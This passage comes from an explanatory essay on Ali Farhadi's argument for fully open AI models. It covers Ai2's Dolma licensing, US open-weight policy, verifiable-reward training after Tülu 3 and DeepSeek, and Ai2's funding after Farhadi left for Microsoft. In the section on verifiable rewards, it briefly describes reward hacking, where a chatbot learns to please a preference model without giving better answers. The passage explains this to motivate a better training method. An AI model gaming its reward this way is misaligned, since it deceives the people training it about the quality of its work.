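| High | Yes | No | No |

A list of banned uses applied at every level. People who released something they had built also had to publish a short report on details such as its intended use, funding, energy consumption and data sources. If someone broke the use restrictions and did not correct the violation within 30 days, Ai2 could publicly name them.

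The licence included a small safe harbour, which GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks* describes as an exemption from liability for what people disclosed in those reports in good faith. But a licence binds only those who accept it, and a novelist who found her book in Dolma had not agreed to its terms.

Ai2 released Dolma as a medium-risk dataset, according to *Dolma* (2023), so people could download it and train on it but not repost it. Eight months later, on 15 April 2024, Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, a licence that lets anyone copy, change and share the data if they credit the source. *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had found unexpected uses for Dolma, such as predicting what closed models had trained on, and needed more flexible terms. VentureBeat reports that Ai2 released the updated OLMo model under Apache 2.0, an open source software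 licence that also permits commercial use.

OLMo's developers defended the model's permissive licence with the marginal risk argument, since comparable models were already available on very permissive terms.

The episode somewhat supports Farhadi's worry about premature rules. A careful group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists wrote restrictions for a new kind of product, and within a year the restrictions on Dolma were hindering useful research. Ai2 could drop them with a blog post, but if they had been law, Congress would have had to amend it. Ai2 did not say whether the restrictions had prevented any harm. Farhadi was chief executive at the time, but Ai2 did not attribute the change to him, and he may or may not have changed his own mind about use restrictions.

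### Ai2's advice to the White House

In March 2025 Ai2 answered a White House request for ideas on a national AI Action Plan. Ai2 (2025) summarized its submission, which was made in the institute's name and not Farhadi's, as two recommendations. The first was that the government should fund many kinds of institutions to build and share open models, data and code. The second was that it should avoid "burdensome requirements on open-source AI", because Ai2 argued that over-regulation in the United States would mean that breakthroughs happen abroad without American input, values or oversight.

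Farhadi also asked for money and appealed to American leadership in his 2023 statement, but his tone on regulation was different. He called "thoughtful regulation" essential for giving developers the right incentives. Ai2's 2025 summary mentions regulation only as something to avoid, and leaves out evaluation, AI literacy and legal protection for developers. The audience may partly explain the change, since a new administration had asked for ways to promote American AI. The two positions are compatible, but the later one offers much less to readers worried about safety.

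### US policy on open weights

Federal policy was moving towards open models by then. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported on whether the government should restrict the release of powerful models' weights. After reading 332 public comments, NTIA concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government watch for growing risks and be ready to act. It also suggested requiring audits and disclosures, "if appropriate", from both closed and open developers.

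The problem with this plan is that evidence of danger may appear only after a developer has released a model, as NTIA acknowledged, and by then it is too late to recall the weights. NTIA's partial answer was to track how long open models take to match closed ones, since a dangerous ability would probably show up in a closed model first. Mozilla now puts that lag at a little over four months, which gives a government little time to study a new risk and agree on a response.

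The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was friendlier to open models. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, by a co-author of Ai2's submission, quotes the main passages. Under the plan, the decision to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", but the government should create a supportive environment for open models. The plan also proposes easier access to computing for academics and start-ups, and help for small businesses that want to adopt open models. Ai2 got much of what it had asked for, including a federal grant for open models in August, though many others had lobbied for similar things.

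The plan also supports part of Farhadi's case for full openness, saying that rigorous academic research often relies on a model's training data as well as its weights. But the policies it lists under open models don't require developers to publish their data, and they offer the same support to companies that release only weights.

Restrictions came up again in 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it" in the previous six weeks. A ban on American releases would have done little about the models people already use, since Chinese developers built seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's August top ten. A ban would also have covered fully open models such as Olmo. However that debate ends, a government could still require developers to disclose their training data, even if they keep their weights private.

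## The argument that openness speeds science and spreads competition

In early 2025 Farhadi told the Associated Press that the biggest threat to innovation in AI was "the closed nature of the practice". He thought AI had advanced because researchers built on one another's published work, and that secrecy makes them repeat expensive experiments that others have already done. He wanted scientists to train their own models instead of only adapting finished ones. He also expected the world to need far more specialised models than a few companies would build.

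### Building on published work

"AI was born and raised in open," Farhadi said in his 2023 keynote, according to Madrona's transcript. The history mostly supports this. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. OpenAI then built GPT on it. Farhadi warned that closing AI off would slow its progress.

Progress hasn't obviously slowed since then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, rates models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Among closed models, the first GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 159. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. AI might have advanced even faster if the companies had shared more, but there is no way to test that. Companies that publish little can still read what everyone else publishes.

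Farhadi had better evidence for his complaint about waste. In the keynote, he described seeing a rival's impressive model and wanting one like it. Without the recipe, he would have to run hundreds of costly experiments to work out what the rival did, using a lot of energy and water. A developer who has the recipe can skip those experiments. Ai2 reported in October 2026 that Google had recreated the training run of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 on its own chips. Google had to pay for that run, but not for the failed experiments that came before it.

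Researchers who study how models learn need the training recipe most. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on the second OLMo generation, cites studies that relied on fully open models to examine how models acquire concepts and memorise text.

The case is less clear for scientists in other fields. Farhadi wanted them to train their own models because parts of science involve a complicated search, such as the search for a gene structure. Ai2's CellOLMo project is now testing how much a text model can help. According to Ai2's *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, the project will combine an open language model such as OLMo with data on single brain cells, starting with an atlas of Alzheimer's disease. One of its main questions is whether a model with knowledge of biological language does better than one trained only on molecular data. If it does, biologists may get further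 by adapting a text model than Farhadi suggested, though they may still want the text model's early checkpoints and data.

### Molmo and the "ocean of models"

Farhadi expected a "ginormous ocean of models", each very good at certain things, rather than a "God-given model that does everything". He told The AI Economy in late 2024 that a general model would be good 80% to 85% of the time, which is enough for a demonstration but not for a product.

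His favourite evidence that more people could build them was Molmo, Ai2's family of models that take images as well as text. Farhadi said Molmo outperformed Meta's Llama models of the same kind after training on 600,000 or 700,000 images, where Meta had used about 6 billion pairs of images and text. He put the ratio at 0.0001, and the arithmetic is right:

600,000 ÷ 6,000,000,000 = 0.0001, or one ten-thousandth

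With 700,000 images, the ratio is about one in 8,600. But the comparison leaves out the roughly 400 million captioned images used to train CLIP, the OpenAI model that supplied Molmo's image component. OpenAI published CLIP's weights but not those images, so Molmo also shows how much a small team can do with open weights. And cheaper training doesn't favour open developers in particular, since a rich company can read about the same method and use it on a larger model.

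General models have improved a lot since 2024, so the 80% to 85% figure is out of date. Nathan Lambert, the lead author of Tülu 3, makes a narrower prediction in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026). He expects closed models to dominate where one person keeps bringing new problems, as office workers do with an assistant, and open models to spread in repetitive, automated tasks. That leaves plenty of room for specialised models in part of the market.

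Farhadi still favours specialised models at Microsoft. His team is working with the Mayo Clinic on a healthcare model that uses the clinic's own data, and he told GeekWire that matching a bigger model's quality at a fraction of the cost is "a no-brainer". Microsoft can build such models without publishing anything, so a future with many specialised models doesn't require openness. But customers who get their models from Microsoft will depend on Microsoft to change them.

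### DeepSeek and verifiable rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well on reasoning tasks as the best closed models of the time. Farhadi called it "a proof point that open source will win" on a GeekWire podcast the next month. GeekWire's summary said that parts of DeepSeek's approach followed earlier work by Ai2, citing reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method from Tülu 3.

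Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward, and developers of chatbots often took the reward from a second model, which they had trained to predict what people prefer. The chatbot could then learn to please the second model without giving better answers, a problem known as reward hacking. RLVR uses a simple check instead:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem with a known solution.
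2. A program compares each final answer with the solution, or runs the model's code against tests. A correct answer earns a reward and a wrong one earns nothing.
3. The training code adjusts the weights to make the successful answers more likely.

*Tülu 3*, by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), used this as the last stage of training, for maths and for following precise instructions such as a word limit. The largest version's score on a set of competition maths problems rose from 59.9 to 67.3 during that stage, while its average over all tests rose by only about a point.

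DeepSeek pushed the idea much further. For an experimental model called R1-Zero, it skipped the usual training on example answers and went straight to reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the formula that turned each answer's reward, *r*, into a training signal, *A*:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Suppose 4 were correct and earned 1 point each, ignoring a separate reward for the right format. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A correct answer therefore counts for more on a hard question than on one the model usually gets right. R1-Zero's accuracy on a well-known American maths competition rose from 15.6%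 to 77.9% during training.

DeepSeek could have borrowed some of the method from Tülu 3, which came out in November 2024, two months before R1. But *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from December, already describes rewarding maths answers and code by fixed rules, and one month is very little time to adopt another laboratory's method and finish a model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek also credits one of its own researchers, Junxiao Song, with introducing rule-based rewards for maths and proposing the algorithm that uses the formula above. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, says "rule-based" and "verifiable" rewards are two names for the same thing. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the method to both Tülu 3 and DeepSeekMath, a DeepSeek paper from early 2024.

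So DeepSeek probably didn't get the idea from Ai2. Ai2 gave the method the name people now use, and published the data and code that let others try it. DeepSeek's influence on Ai2 is easier to see, since Olmo 3's "RL-Zero" models share the approach and part of the name of DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

DeepSeek's success only partly supports Farhadi's case. The company published R1's weights and a detailed account of its methods, but not its training data, so R1 was not open source by the definition Farhadi gave the Associated Press around the same time. Other laboratories still learned a great deal from it. DeepSeek may have learned from closed models too, since its researchers found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web pages they used for training.

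Farhadi also told GeekWire that the United States had "only one way" to keep its edge, which was to promote open approaches. He said no amount of money would let a country move as fast without "communal, global efforts". Yet the highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index in May 2026 were American and closed. Openness also helps researchers in every country who can read English and rent chips, so it could speed up American research without preserving an American lead. His claim is more convincing if limited to open models, because Chinese developers built most of the popular ones. Lambert expects American open models to slowly regain ground from early 2027.

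### How far behind open models are

Olmo 3 came closer to its open-weight rivals than one would expect from its budget. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-weight Think version beat Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 3 and a model of the same size trained on R1's answers. The Think version came close to Qwen 3 after training on roughly a sixth as many tokens. Ai2 then ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1, which scored at least 5 points higher on the maths competition and 20 higher on a test of following instructions.

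Ai2 ran these tests itself, against models of similar size. Qwen 3 was about seven months old when Olmo 3 came out, and much larger models were well ahead of both. Still, a nonprofit that published everything had nearly matched one of the world's best-funded open-weight developers at that size, so publishing the data evidently doesn't necessarily make a model bad.

Most measurements of the gap between open and closed models cover open-weight models, and fully open models are further behind. In the table, the August figure comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The other figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

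| Published | Ability | How far the best open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

In late 2024 Farhadi said the gap between open and closed models was narrowing. The gap in general ability has been roughly steady since late 2025, which is impressive given how much more computing power the closed developers have. Lambert was surprised that they hadn't pulled further ahead. But he thinks closed models are more reliable than open ones with similar scores, and he expects the closed American labs to pull clearly ahead, partly because they can learn from how customers use their products.

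Open models have also become more useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But it also claims that newer open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

Open-weight models are good for competition because anyone with the hardware can sell access to them, so their developers can't keep prices high for long. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. In its survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Open models reached finished products less often, which Mozilla blames on poor tools for running them, not on the models.

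Nearly all of this competition comes from open weights, though. Full openness matters more when a developer stops releasing its models openly. Meta, which had become known in AI for giving Llama away, released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 only through its own service. People can keep using the old Llama weights, but nobody outside Meta can retrain Llama from scratch on better data. Anyone with enough money could do that with Olmo, even if Ai2 stopped working on it.

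### Who can pay for it

Ai2's largest grant for open models is $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year, from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, and the chipmaker Nvidia. The leading companies each spend billions of dollars a year on computing, more than 30 times as much. The grant could pay for about eleven training runs a year like Olmo 3's main one if Ai2 spent none of it on staff or on the experiments that precede a run.

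Money was also the main reason Ai2 gave for Farhadi's departure, which it announced on 12 March 2026. Bill Hilf, the board chair, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale and that this was "really hard" inside a nonprofit. The board had to consider whether trying to keep up with the tech giants was the best use of philanthropic money. Hilf and Farhadi had been discussing the change for about six months, so the talks began before Ai2 released Olmo 3.

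Ai2's main funder may have been losing interest in such models too. The Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Paul Allen's instructions, had been giving Ai2 an overall annual budget. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund was moving to grants for specific proposals and would probably favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its broader strategies.

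Farhadi took much of Ai2's expertise with him to Microsoft. Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo; Ranjay Krishna, who led Molmo; and Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, joined at about the same time. GeekWire found that by May at least ten former Ai2 staff had moved there, including the core of the OLMo team. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures".

Farhadi still backs open source, though Microsoft doesn't seem to plan an open release soon. In August 2026 he told GeekWire that the industry had changed since his time at Ai2, with more credible Western open models and businesses forming around them. He also described how Microsoft helps customers keep their data and ways of working out of shared models, whereas at Ai2 he had asked developers to publish both. "We all thought that IP [intellectual property] is your data," he said. "But we learned that IP is also how you work."

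His move doesn't refute the argument, since a researcher can believe it and still choose to work where there is more computing power. If a developer publishes everything, the whole field benefits but the developer bears the cost, so companies will tend to share less than would be best for science. That is a good reason for governments to fund open models, as Ai2 had asked.

But the move counts against his stronger claims. Farhadi had said that money could not make up for the lack of a communal effort, yet he left that effort for a much richer company. The Western models he mentioned are also a weak reason to worry less about openness, since most of the prominent ones are released without their full training data. Public and charitable money can currently fund fully open models that are good enough for a lot of science, but not ones that compete with the best closed models.

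### Ai2 after Farhadi

Ai2 has kept publishing. In May 2026 it used the grant from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia to bring a new computing cluster online. In October it presented Olmo Hybrid, which changes how the model keeps track of earlier text. Olmo Hybrid matched the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 on a test of general knowledge after training on 49% fewer tokens. Ai2 was already pretraining the next Olmo with a related design, and had released code for training large models of that kind.

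A climate project also fits the reported turn towards practical uses. In November, Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting the climate 5 to 50 years ahead. Ai2 also plans to release the training code, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model into a tool* (Bishop, 2026).

On 30 November Ai2 began a week of fully open releases with Olmicro, five small language models ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Ai2 built all five to the same design and published checkpoints from throughout their training, so researchers can see how abilities develop as models grow. A university group can afford to experiment on models this small, although they are no use for competing with OpenAI.

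DR Tulu 2, released the next day, gives some support to Farhadi's prediction about specialised models. It has only 4 billion weights and is built only to search for sources and write up an answer. In Ai2's tests on ten benchmarks, it beat a research agent built on an Nvidia model with 120 billion weights by more than 8 points on average. Ai2 trained it on a stored collection of web pages instead of the live web. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that this cut the search fees in an experiment from $4,548 to $17.52. Ai2 released the software so that other researchers can build their own collections.
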